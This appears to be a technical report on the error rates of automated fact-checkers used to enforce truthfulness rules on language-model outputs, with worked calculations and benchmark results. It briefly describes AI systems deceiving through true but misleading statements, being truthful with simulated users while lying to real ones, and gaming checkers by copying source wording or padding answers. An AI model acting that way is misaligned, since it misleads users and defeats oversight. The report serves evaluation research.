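# Error rates of automated fact-checking as a truthfulness verifier for model outputs

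## The truthfulness rule and the two errors a checker can make

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether statements are true. Much recent work applies it to the output of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The software breaks a model's answer into single factual statements, searches for evidence on each one, and accepts or rejects it. Researchers often use the results to score how factual a model is. Using the software to enforce a truthfulness rule would be more demanding. A regulator, a certifying body or the developer would require that a model's outputs contain no false statements, and the software would check whether the outputs comply.

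A truthfulness rule requires the factual statements in a model's outputs to be true. Here, a claim is one such statement, judged by itself, and a checker is an automated system that accepts or rejects claims. A checker can make two errors. It can accept a false claim and so miss a breach of the rule, or reject a true claim and so penalise a model that followed the rule.

### Why regulate the text

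The rule responds to the worry that AI systems will deceive or manipulate people, but manipulation is hard to observe. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define it as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. An attempt succeeds only if it changes someone's view, and readers of a transcript cannot tell whether it did. So they ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100, then either talked with a model that had a covert goal or read static information cards. Afterward, they gave their final stance and faced tasks that tested whether they would act on it. It is not feasible to run such experiments for every answer a chatbot gives.

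The same difficulty arises in law. *Prohibited practices*, a guide to the European Union's AI Act from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the conditions that must all hold for the Act's ban on harmful manipulation to apply. Someone must market, put into service or use an AI system; the system must deploy subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques; these must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour; and they must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. An inspector who has only the system's output would struggle to verify most of these conditions. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) organises the possible definitions of manipulation along four axes (incentives, intent, covertness and harm), and an inspector cannot establish any of them from the output alone.

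*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes a truthfulness rule, which compares a system's statements with the world and ignores its beliefs. Whether a statement is false looks easier to judge than whether it caused damage or was honest. The paper rejects a standard against damaging falsehoods because an enforcer would have to trace causes well beyond the statement and would miss people who never noticed that they had been deceived. It also considers an honesty standard, which would require a system to state only what it believes. Enforcing that standard requires some way to read the system's beliefs. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), interpretability techniques, which examine a network's internal workings, can suggest what a system takes to be true in some cases, but that is not enough for a general rule. An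 honesty standard also leaves a loophole, because training that rewards a falsehood and punishes only insincerity can produce a system that sincerely believes the falsehood.

The drawback of a rule against false claims is that it misses a good deal of deception. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) separates three mechanisms of deception: fabrication, omission, and "pragmatic distortion", meaning technically true statements that mislead through framing or selective emphasis. A sales chatbot that mentions only the favourable trials of a supplement misleads customers without breaking the rule. Training that rewards persuasion and punishes only falsehood would even favour this kind of answer.

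Evans and colleagues accept the gap. Their target is what they call narrow truthfulness, while broad truthfulness would also forbid misleading with true statements. They prefer the narrow standard because vague standards are hard to enforce. Their partial remedy is to let users cross-examine the system, for example by asking whether a day of independent research would change the user's mind. This helps only if the system answers such questions and someone can check the answers.

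### Versions of the rule

The plainest version of the truthfulness rule forbids false claims. China's 2023 draft rules for generative AI, the *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, required that generated content "shall be true and accurate". Formally, for every statement S, if the system states S, then S is true. A system that says nothing satisfies this rule, so any workable version must also require the system to be useful. Enforcement is a harder problem because no enforcer has a complete list of truths to compare statements against.

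A second version of the rule therefore forbids claims that the evidence doesn't support. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical definition, in which a knowledge source such as Wikipedia or Google Search supports a claim if at least one passage in it undebatably does. Most of the difficulty then lies in choosing the source.

The version of the truthfulness rule in *Truthful AI* forbids negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Applying the rule requires judging these two conditions separately.

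One truthfulness rule concerns statements that are likely to be false. Evaluators judge a statement using all the information they have, including anything learned after the system made it. The acceptable level of doubt depends on the context and on how confident the system sounded, so a statement that is more than 50% likely to be true can still fail if its wording suggested near certainty. On disputed questions, such as the effect of minimum wages on employment, Evans and colleagues would penalise overconfident answers and permit suitably hedged ones.

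The other judgement is whether a statement was negligent, which depends on what the system could have known. It ignores how capable the particular system is, because otherwise companies would gain by deploying weak ones. Evans and colleagues suggest two ways to judge negligence. First, evaluators could put other AI systems in the same situation. In their example, a system that sells hats tells customers that the hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one band of it (UVB). The claim was negligent if nearly all comparable systems would give a more truthful answer or admit that they do not know. Second, evaluators could train benchmark systems to predict their own accuracy scores, and call a statement negligent when both the evaluators and the benchmark systems score it below a threshold. This standard rises as the benchmark systems improve.

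Legal scholarship has moved in a similar direction. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* argues for a duty on providers to reduce "careless speech", which is confident and plausible output that contains inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. A review, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), suggests that truthfulness may be the wrong standard even if evaluators could apply it perfectly, since some falsehoods benefit the listener. Evans and colleagues would allow such falsehoods if they came with a caveat.

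A checker that compares claims with evidence can directly apply the rule against unsupported claims. It can apply the rule against false claims only to the extent that its evidence is correct and complete. To apply the rule against negligence, it would also need a component that estimates what other systems could have determined.

### One answer, step by step

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) sets out the usual design in four steps: split the answer into claims, retrieve evidence for each, label each one supported or not supported, and combine the labels into a judgement on the whole. Suppose a user asks about a lighthouse, and the model replies: "The lighthouse at Carrow Point opened in 1874. Ann Reed designed it and also built the harbour wall. It got an electric lamp in 1931 and is the loveliest on the coast." (The place and the people are invented.)

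Extraction turns the three sentences into four claims. It replaces "it" with the name of the lighthouse so that each claim makes sense alone, and drops "the loveliest on the coast" because it is an opinion. The checker then searches the web for each claim and gives a verdict on it.

| Claim | What the search finds | Verdict | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse opened in 1874 | A county history with this date | Supported | True |
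| Ann Reed designed the lighthouse | The same county history | Supported | True |
| Ann Reed built the harbour wall | Nothing; the only record is a ledger in the town archive | Not supported | True |
| The lighthouse got an electric lamp in 1931 | A tourist page that misprints 1913 | Supported | False |

The last step combines the verdicts. Under a strict rule, an answer passes only if every claim in it passes, so the checker blocks this one. The block is correct because the answer does contain a falsehood, but the checker reached it by rejecting a true claim and accepting a false one. Some systems then repair the answer. The one that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe has a language model correct or remove rejected claims. Here the repair would delete the true claim about the harbour wall, keep the wrong date, and produce an answer that passes. Error rates on claims and on whole answers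 therefore need separate counts.

Many systems report a fraction instead of a strict verdict. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues define "factual precision" as the share of an answer's claims that the source supports, which is 3/4 here if we accept the checker's verdicts. Their "factual recall" is the number of supported claims divided by a target number K, capped at 1, and it penalises answers that say too little. Both scores measure the answer, not how good the checker is, although "precision" and "recall" are also used as names for measures of a checker's performance.

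Checkers differ in how they split text into claims and gather evidence. SAFE, a well-known checker, searches the web for every individual fact. *EAVer* (Yu, 2026) instead trains one agent that groups related claims, searches only where its confidence is low, and reuses evidence between claims. The small models in *MiniCheck* (2024) judge whole sentences against a document without splitting them, although one sentence can contain several facts. In an example from that paper, a sentence about what airlines can and cannot control contains four facts, one of which the source does not support.

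Extraction can also cause errors. If the extraction step had skipped the claim about the electric lamp, the wrong date would have reached the user unchecked, and a test that starts from already extracted claims would miss this failure. Ambiguity can cause errors too. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means height above sea level and false if it means volume. Evans and colleagues would score each reading and weight it by how likely listeners are to understand the sentence that way.

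A checker usually bases its verdict on a numerical score. *MiniCheck*'s models, for example, score each pair of document and claim and label the claim supported if the score exceeds a threshold, which is 0.5 by default. With a higher threshold, the checker accepts fewer false claims but rejects more true ones. Its error rates therefore vary with the threshold, and a published pair of rates describes only one setting.

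### Supported and true

The lighthouse table shows both kinds of mismatch between support and truth. The tourist page supports a false date, and the web offers no support for a true statement about the wall. The checker read its evidence correctly in both cases, so a flawless reader of the same pages would have returned the same verdicts.

Researchers score a checker against reference labels, usually human verdicts on the same claims. In many tests, the human judged only whether a given document supports the claim. *MiniCheck* sorts claims into two classes, supported and unsupported by the document provided, so "unsupported" covers both claims that the document contradicts and claims that it never mentions. An error rate from such a test measures how well the checker compares claims with documents. To measure how often the checker accepts false claims, one must also count the cases where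 the evidence is wrong, missing or out of date. Some designs try to allow for bad evidence. The checker in *FACTCORRECTOR* starts from a 0.99 probability that a reliable source is right and a lower probability for weaker sources, but someone still has to decide which sources are reliable.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a checker judges 1,000 claims and the right answers are known. The numbers are again invented.

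| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| True claims | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

The false accept rate is the share of false claims that the checker accepts, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The false reject rate is the share of true claims that it rejects, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Prevalence is the share of all claims that are false before any check, here 10%. Residual error is the share of accepted claims that are false, here 20 of 875, or about 2.3%. When the reference labels record whether a claim is supported rather than whether it is true, the same definitions apply with "unsupported" in place of "false" and "supported" in place of "true".

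Residual error is the figure closest to what a user experiences, but it depends on both the checker and the model. If half the model's claims were false and the checker's two rates stayed the same, 100 of every 575 accepted claims would be false, a residual error of 17%.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 93.5% in the table, but a checker that accepts every claim would reach 90%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of true claims judged correctly (95%) and the share of false claims judged correctly (80%), which gives 87.5%. The checker that accepts everything gets 50%. Balanced accuracy also has a weakness for enforcement, because a checker with a 5% false accept rate and a 20% false reject rate would score the same 87.5% but let through only a quarter as many falsehoods.

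Precision is the share of the checker's positive verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of actual positives that the checker finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). All three depend on which class an author calls "positive", so the same 1,000 verdicts produce two very different sets of figures.

| Measure | "Positive" = true or supported | "Positive" = false or unsupported |
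|---|---|---|
| Precision | 855/875 = 97.7% | 80/125 = 64% |
| Recall | 855/900 = 95% | 80/100 = 80% |
| F1 | 96.3% | 71.1% |
| False positive rate | 20% (the false accept rate) | 5% (the false reject rate) |

Papers differ on whether "positive" means a supported claim or an error, and some mix the two conventions. *MiniCheck* codes a supported claim as 1, which suggests that support is the positive class, yet it says the false positive rate should be low because most generated statements are correct. That reasoning makes sense only if a false positive is a correct statement flagged as an error.

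Converting is simple once the convention is clear. If "positive" means true, the false reject rate is 1 minus recall and the residual error is 1 minus precision. If "positive" means false, the false accept rate is 1 minus recall. The remaining rate then requires the prevalence. Write π for prevalence, P for precision and R for recall, with "positive" meaning false. Correct rejections make up πR of all claims. They are a share P of all rejections, so wrong rejections make up πR(1 − P)/P of all claims, and dividing by the share of true claims gives

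false reject rate = πR(1 − P) / (P(1 − π)).

With the numbers above, this is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.36 / (0.64 × 0.9), or 5%, as expected. If "positive" means true, the same reasoning gives a false accept rate of (1 − π)R(1 − P)/(Pπ). If a paper reports precision and recall without the prevalence, readers can calculate only one of the two error rates.

### Scores and certificates

A checker with sizeable errors can still rank models correctly. Suppose the checker from the table tests one model whose claims are false 10% of the time and another whose claims are false 30% of the time. It rejects 12.5% of the first model's claims and 27.5% of the second's. These rejection rates differ from the actual rates of false claims, but they put the models in the right order. That may be good enough for a leaderboard, provided the checker's error rates are about the same on both models.

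Issuing a certificate means making the stronger claim that, at a given confidence, the error rate in a defined population of outputs is below a given bound. Both the error level and the description of the population have to be right. Evans and colleagues distinguish certification, done before a system goes into use, from adjudication, which deals with alleged violations afterwards. Certification needs large samples. If a system states a negligent falsehood on one input in 1,000, evaluators need at least thousands of inputs to estimate the rate. That is too many to judge by hand, so they have to automate at least part of the work.

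The sample also has to resemble real use, because a system might be truthful with simulated users and lie to actual people. Adjudication avoids this problem because it works on real conversations. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could also search a system's first few hundred conversations after release, with the users' consent. The choice of measure matters too, because if the certificate limits falsehoods per claim, a developer can meet the limit by padding answers with obvious truths.

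A larger sample does not reduce the checker's error rates. The checker in the table would reject about 5% of the claims of a model that never said anything false, however many claims it checked. To certify a rate of false claims below 5%, an evaluator has to know the checker's error rates well enough to correct for them, or find a better checker.

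## How low the error rates would have to be

Whether a checker's error rates are low enough for a truthfulness rule depends on how often the model is wrong, how many claims its answers contain, and how many false answers the enforcer will tolerate. For example, suppose that 5% of a model's claims are false, that the checker accepts 20% of false claims and rejects 10% of true ones, and that every answer contains 20 claims. Suppose also, for now, that errors are independent, so one false claim or wrong verdict in an answer does not make another more likely. The figures below are this report's own calculations from these assumptions, except those with a named source.

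A prevalence of 5% is realistic for a chatbot from 2025. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* puts the share of incorrect claims at 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking and 12.9% for the older GPT-4o. The later GPT-5.2 Thinking had an error rate below 1% in five domains, including law and finance, when it could browse the web, according to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). There is no comparable figure for the newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) uses prompts chosen to provoke errors, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations in which users had flagged errors. OpenAI warns that neither set shows how often errors occur in ordinary use.

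The figure for GPT-5.2 also depends on a checker, because a language model with web access looked for the errors. A checker that flags under 1% of all claims can wrongly reject at most about 1% of the true ones. But it could accept any share of the false ones, so the real prevalence of errors might be higher.

### Residual error

Out of 1,000 claims in the example, 50 are false and 950 are true. The checker accepts 10 of the false claims and 855 of the true ones, so 10 of the 865 accepted claims are false, a residual error of about 1.2%. In general, with prevalence p, false accept rate a and false reject rate r,

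residual error = pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − r)).

The checker also rejects 135 claims, 40 false and 95 true. About 70% of the rejected claims are therefore true, even though the checker judges 90% of true claims correctly. This happens because true claims are much more common than false ones.

*Odds Law* (2026) expresses the same relationship in odds. When a checker accepts a claim, the odds that the claim is true are multiplied by (1 − r)/a. In the example this factor is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, so the check raises the odds from 19 to 1 to 85.5 to 1. Halving the false accept rate would double the factor to 9, while eliminating false rejections would raise it only to 5.

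### From claims to whole answers

Users read whole answers, and an answer contains many claims, any of which could be false. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* notes that error rates are therefore far lower per claim than per response. In the example, 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, of answers contain at least one false claim before any fact-checking.

Under a strict rule, an answer passes only if the checker accepts all 20 of its claims. The checker accepts a random claim with probability 0.865, so 0.865^20, or about 5.5%, of answers pass. The share that pass and contain no false claim is 0.855^20, or about 4.4%. The ratio of these shares is 79%, so about 21% of passed answers still contain a falsehood. The check reduces the share of answers with a falsehood from 64% to 21%, but it blocks nearly 95% of all answers, including 88% of those that are entirely true.

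Deleting only the rejected claims wastes much less than blocking the whole answer, because users lose just a tenth of the true claims. Each of the original 20 claims has a 1% chance of being false and passing the check (5% × 20%), so 18% of delivered answers contain a falsehood (1 − 0.99^20), a slightly lower share than with blocking. But a deleted claim may have been a qualification that the rest of the answer needed.

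Real tests also show larger errors for whole answers than for single claims. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared the error rates that five checkers reported for various models with the rates that human labels implied. On one set of dialogue summaries, the checker based on GPT-4 Turbo underestimated a model's error rate by up to 12.9 percentage points for single claims and up to 29.8 points for whole summaries.

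### The false accept rate that a strict rule needs

Suppose the enforcer wants 99% of passed answers to be free of falsehood. With 20 independent claims per answer, each accepted claim must be true with probability 0.99^(1/20), which allows a residual error R of about 0.05%. Solving the formula for a gives

a = R(1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − R)),

which is 0.86%, or about 0.9%. The checker in the example would have to miss 23 times fewer false claims than it does.

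The limit depends heavily on prevalence and answer length. The table gives the highest false accept rate that meets the 99% target with a false reject rate of 10%.

| Claims per answer | 1% of claims false | 5% of claims false | 10% of claims false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12.8% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 0.86% | 0.41% |
| 60 | 1.5% | 0.29% | 0.14% |

All three lengths are realistic. OpenAI's chart shows an average of 7.2 correct claims per response for gpt-5-thinking. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted about 60 facts in each biography GPT-4o wrote, not including the first sentence. It also found that the share of supported facts fell from 94.5% in biographies of about 100 words to 90.5% in those of about 500. A long answer therefore moves the requirement both down the table and to the right.

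The false reject rate hardly changes the limit on a, which would rise only from 0.86% to 0.96% if there were no false rejections. But it does determine whether the system is usable. If the checker in the example met the 0.86% limit but rejected 10% of true claims, only 4.4% of answers would pass. For 90% of entirely true 20-claim answers to pass, the false reject rate would have to be about 0.5%. A strict rule on long answers therefore needs both error rates below 1%.

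### When errors cluster

Real errors are correlated. A model that knows little about a subject tends to make several false claims about it, and one misleading web page can cause several wrong verdicts.

Chakrabarti's *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) measured how false claims cluster in answers from four small models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A claim was 1.28 to 2.85 times as likely to be unsupported if the claim before it was unsupported. Part of this effect arises because some topics are harder than others. Among answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, the ratio was only 1.08 to 1.71. A Claude model with web search labeled the claims. Chakrabarti did not validate this checker against human verdicts, so clustered labeling mistakes could have inflated the ratios.

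Zhao and colleagues found weaker clustering in GPT-4o's biographies. The correlation between errors was about 0.1 for neighbouring facts and close to zero for facts further apart. However, their measure compares each fact with the average for its own answer, so it would miss any tendency for some answers to be much worse than others, which matters a great deal for a rule that blocks whole answers.

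The next table uses the same averages as the example (5% false claims, 20% false accepts, 10% false rejects) and changes only where the errors occur.

| Where the errors fall | Answers that pass | Passed answers with a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| All errors independent | 5.5% | 21% |
| All false claims in a quarter of answers, where 20% of claims are false | 9.2% | 0.7% |
| All false accepts in a fifth of answers, where the checker accepts every false claim | 6.2% | 30% |
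| All false claims in a quarter of answers, and all false accepts in a fifth of those | 10% | 9% |
| All false rejects in a tenth of answers, where the checker rejects every true claim | 40% | 19% |

Clustered false claims make a strict rule work much better, because an answer with four false claims gives the checker four chances to catch one. Much of that benefit disappears if the checker tends to miss all the false claims in an answer together. The worst case is a checker that misses errors on the same subjects where the model makes them, which is plausible if both learned from similar text or rely on the same websites. Clustered false rejections mainly affect usefulness, ruining a few answers completely and leaving the others intact.

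Deleting rejected claims is more predictable than blocking answers. However the errors cluster, the share of delivered answers that contain a falsehood cannot exceed the number of claims per answer times the chance that a claim is false and accepted. In the example, that limit is 20 × 1%, or 20%. A false accept rate of 1% would lower the limit to 20 × 5% × 1%, or 1%, and so meet the 99% target, provided that the 5% of claims that are false and the 1% false accept rate are correct averages for the answers in question.

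Clustering also makes it less effective to check each claim several times. If three independent checks all had to accept a claim, the false accept rate would fall from 20% to 0.2^3, or 0.8%, which is close to the required level, though the false reject rate would rise to 27%. But repeated checks tend to miss the same false claims. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models this by giving each false claim its own probability of being accepted. The false claims that pass the first check are mostly those with a high probability, so later checks catch a smaller share of them.

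In a simulated example by Han, half the answers are wrong, one check accepts 30% of the wrong ones, and the correlation between two checks is 0.3. After five checks, 4.7% of accepted answers are wrong, compared with 0.24% if the checks were independent. By the same formula and with the same correlation, three checks with a 20% false accept rate would accept 5% of false claims, compared with 0.8% if they were independent. If the checker accepts some false claims every time, repeating the check will not remove them.

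It is less clear how strongly real checkers' errors correlate. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the automatic checkers that developers use to reward models during training, reports a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight attempts at the same prompt. Part of this correlation may reflect the prompt's difficulty. The results are worse for models that check their own work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which tested models on medical questions about images, the odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times higher when the model's original answer was incorrect. Han also cites a test of 14 open models, which on average missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves but caught the same errors when they appeared to come from elsewhere. Han therefore recommends using a checker from a different model family, or one with different evidence, rather than more rounds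 of the same check.

### The cost of proof

An enforcer also needs evidence that the checker meets the limit. The smallest test that can provide it takes a random sample of false claims and requires the checker to reject all of them. If the true false accept rate is a, the checker passes a test of n claims with probability (1 − a)^n. For 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5% when a is exactly at the limit, so

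n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − a).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* uses the same relationship in medicine to estimate the highest rate a side effect could have when no patient in a trial has had it. When *a* is 0.86%, *n* is 348, so the test needs about 350 claims known to be false.

Finding false claims takes far more work than checking them. If 5% of a model's claims are false, people would have to label about 7,000 claims to find 350 false ones. Sample-size formulas for medical tests also depend on prevalence. The one in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* divides by it, because how often a test misses a disease can be measured only in patients who have the disease.

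A more truthful model does not greatly reduce the labeling needed for the proof. If only 1% of claims were false, the limit on a would rise to 4.5%, and a test with 66 false claims would be enough, but finding them would require about 6,600 labels.

Researchers could avoid most of this labelling by planting false claims in the text. Han objects that the results can be misleading, because a checker may be excellent at catching random errors but poor at catching those a particular model tends to make. The claims should also come from many different answers. If 350 false claims come from only 50 answers and the checker's misses cluster within answers, the test provides much less information than 350 independent claims would.

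A test that allows no misses is also hard to pass. A checker with a false accept rate of 0.5%, well within the limit, would reject all 348 false claims, and so pass, only 17% of the time. Even at 0.1%, it would fail about 30% of the time. Allowing one miss would make the test easier to pass, but would require about 550 false claims, or 11,000 labels.

All of this assumes that the labels are right. Suppose 1% of the claims labelled false are actually true. A perfect checker would accept those claims, and the test would count each one as a miss. A set of 348 claims would contain 3.5 mislabelled claims on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.99^348, or 3%, so a perfect checker would fail the test 97% of the time.

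Keeping errors to 1% of the "false" labels is also demanding. True claims are 19 times as common as false ones, so annotators could mislabel only about one true claim in 1,900. If they mislabelled one in 100, about 16% of the "false" labels would be wrong, and a perfect checker would appear to have a false accept rate of 16%. People do not agree this closely on facts. When Zhao and colleagues had three annotators judge 786 facts with full access to the internet, the agreement score was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

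Public health programmes face a similar problem when they try to show that a disease has almost disappeared, because an imperfect test will produce some positives even where nobody is infected. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* calculates how many positives a survey can find and still show that the disease is rarer than a target, given the test's error rates. An evaluator could likewise allow for a certain number of apparent misses due to wrong labels, but would need a larger sample and a reliable estimate of how often the labels are wrong. Otherwise, a bad checker could pass because the evaluator blamed its misses on the annotators.

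### Who sets the tolerance

The 99% target in the example is arbitrary, and a different target would change both the limit and what is given up to meet it. The next table uses 20 claims per answer, a prevalence of 5% and a false reject rate of 10%.

| Passed answers free of falsehood | Highest false accept rate | False claims needed, no misses allowed | Claims to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.0% | 32 | 640 |
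| 99% | 0.86% | 348 | 7,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.086% | 3,500 | 70,000 |

Statistics cannot determine which row is appropriate. *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* makes this point about medical tests. It calculates that at 5% prevalence, researchers would need 26,580 people to measure a sensitivity and specificity of 70% with a narrow margin of error, and advises them to consider first whether 70% would satisfy the test's users.

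One way to set a tolerance is to compare the harm of passing a false claim with the harm of rejecting a true one. Let k be the number of true claims that users would give up to avoid one false claim. Passing a claim is worthwhile if its chance of being false is below 1/(1 + k). The checker in the example rejects 95 true claims for every 40 false ones, so following its rejections does more good than harm only if k is above about 2.4.

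For a trivia question, k might be 10, since a wrong date and a refusal to answer are both merely annoying. Claims with up to a 9% chance of being false would be acceptable, and the example's average residual error of 1.2% is well within that. For the dose of a medicine, k might be 1,000, which lowers the acceptable chance to 0.1%, so the same checker would pass far too many false claims.

Medicine, however, does not always call for stricter rejection. If a checker blocks a true warning that two drugs interact dangerously, the patient may be worse off than if it had passed a minor falsehood about when one of the drugs went on sale. Medical answers may therefore need both a low false reject rate and a low false accept rate, and a checker can lower both only by becoming more accurate. Godbole and Jia recommend that designers publish the two rates separately because the consequences of each error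 differ between users.

Developers already measure errors separately for some subjects. The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* include a separate set of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, on the grounds that correct answers matter most there. The results compare models with one another but do not set a maximum error rate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* treats errors as worse than abstentions, which implies that k is above 1, but it does not give a value for k.

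A developer that chose its own value would have a reason to choose a low one, since blocked answers drive customers away and the harm from a false answer falls mostly on other people. A regulator would have the opposite bias if the public blamed it for falsehoods that got through but never noticed the true answers that were blocked. If the tolerance varies with context, as Evans and colleagues propose, someone has to sort contexts as well as claims. In a general-purpose chatbot, a question about grapefruit can be about cooking or heart medication. If software sorts the questions, it would sometimes apply the tolerance meant for trivia to medical answers, and the enforcer would have to measure that error rate too.

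## Tests in which the checker is given the source document

A checker's easiest task is to read one document and one claim and decide whether the document supports the claim. The researchers have already extracted the claim and chosen the evidence, so these tests skip two steps at which a working fact-checker can fail. They also measure whether the document supports the claim, not whether the claim is true. Even on this task, the stricter checkers of late 2026 accept roughly 13% to 23% of unsupported claims on the main benchmark, far above the 0.86% maximum under the strict rule for 20-claim answers.

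### LLM-AggreFact and MiniCheck

The main benchmark is LLM-AggreFact, which *MiniCheck* introduced in 2024. It first pooled ten datasets in which people had labelled claims against documents, and later added an eleventh, RAGTruth, a set of texts that models wrote from supplied material. The claims come from summaries of news, interviews and meetings, from chatbot and search-engine answers, from steps in models' reasoning, and from Wikipedia. Nobody inserted errors on purpose, so nearly all the mistakes are ones that models made.

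The test half now holds 29,320 claims. About 22% are unsupported, but the share ranges from 8% in RAGTruth to 77% in REVEAL, the set of reasoning steps. The benchmark's headline score is the unweighted mean of the balanced accuracy on each dataset, so WiCE, the Wikipedia set, counts as much with 358 test claims as RAGTruth does with 16,371.

The same paper trained small checkers for this task. Few human-labelled errors were available for training, so the researchers had GPT-4 write examples. In one method, they split a claim into facts, and for each fact GPT-4 wrote two sentences that established it only when combined. A document containing all these sentences supports the claim, but one that omits a sentence usually does not. In the other method, GPT-4 summarised part of a real document, and the researchers removed the document's sentences one at a time to see which facts lost their support.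 The examples from both methods require a model to check every fact in a claim and combine information from different sentences.

The best of these checkers has 770 million parameters, which is small for a language model. It was trained on about 14,000 of the synthetic examples and 21,000 older ones, and scored 74.7% against GPT-4's 75.3%. Running it on the test set as it stood then cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4. Splitting the claims into single facts before checking them doubled GPT-4's cost and raised its score by only 0.3 points.

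### Two error rates behind one score

In January 2025, Godbole and Jia reported both error rates for five checkers on the benchmark's development half. They split RAGTruth into its four parts, bringing the total to 14 datasets. The table gives the averages.

| Checker | False accept rate | False reject rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 34.1% | 12.1% | 76.9% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 30.6% | 16.0% | 76.7% |
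| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 24.4% | 29.0% | 73.3% |
| MiniCheck-Flan-T5 | 30.6% | 23.8% | 72.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.7% | 21.0% | 72.2% |

All five checkers accepted between a quarter and a third of unsupported claims. The two best checkers also had the largest gaps between their accuracy on supported claims and their accuracy on unsupported ones, with differences of more than 20 points on 7 of the 14 datasets.

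The rates also varied greatly with the type of text. GPT-4 Turbo accepted 14.5% of the unsupported claims in FactCheck-GPT, which come from ChatGPT's answers, and 71.2% of those in AggreFact-CNN, which come from summaries of news articles. An enforcer who measured the checker on the first type and used it on the second would underestimate its false-accept rate by a factor of about five.

ExpertQA, a set of answers to questions written by experts, is the hardest dataset. GPT-4 Turbo falsely rejected 32% of its supported claims and falsely accepted 47% of its unsupported claims. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B falsely rejected 47% and falsely accepted 33%. Their balanced accuracies were 61% and 60%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The two checkers are nearly tied on the leaderboard, but they would behave quite differently as filters.

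### Copied wording and paraphrase

Part of the variation comes from how closely a claim follows the wording of its source. Godbole and Jia measured this as the share of a claim's adjacent word pairs that also appear in the document. In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the highest overlap. A claim that copies a sentence from its source but changes one detail can be unsupported even though most of its words match. The checkers were also more likely to reject supported claims that used few of the source's words.

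Both errors matter for a truthfulness rule. A model trained to pass such a checker could raise its pass rate by copying more from its sources, without becoming more accurate. A model that explained its sources in its own words would have more of its true claims rejected.

Long documents cause another kind of false rejection. Some checkers can process only a few hundred words at a time, so they check a claim against each chunk separately and accept it if any chunk supports it. They may reject a supported claim that connects the beginning of a document with its end, because no single chunk supports the whole claim. When Godbole and Jia limited Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B to chunks of 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), its false reject rate on WiCE rose from 16% to 36%. Newer models that accept long inputs largely avoid this problem.

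### What threshold tuning repaired

A checker can give some wrong verdicts and still estimate a model's error rate accurately if its false accepts and false rejects cancel out, but often they did not. GPT-4 Turbo underestimated one model's share of faulty dialogue summaries by 29.8 points, and MiniCheck-RoBERTa overestimated it by the same amount, although the two checkers' balanced accuracies on that dataset were within half a point of each other.

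The checkers were somewhat more reliable at comparing models. Where the human labels showed that one model was significantly more accurate than another, no checker rated the less accurate model significantly higher. But GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of the pairs of models, either missing a real difference or reporting one that the human labels did not show.

Godbole and Jia then tried to correct the estimates. They took human-labelled claims from one model, adjusted Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's threshold until its estimate for that model matched the human labels, and applied the same threshold to five other models. The table shows the average error in the estimated rate of unsupported claims, in percentage points, on the four parts of RAGTruth.

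| Material | No correction | Threshold tuned to the error rate | Threshold tuned to balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles (CNN/Daily Mail) | 3.9 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news | 3.0 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to web questions | 14.4 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Descriptions of businesses (Yelp) | 15.4 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Tuning to the error rate helped in all four cases, while tuning to the leaderboard's own measure made every estimate worse. Correcting the estimates with the checker's measured error rates helped on the web questions but hurt on the other three. The correction failed badly when the labelled claims came from the most accurate model, because such a model makes too few errors to give a good estimate of how often the checker misses one.

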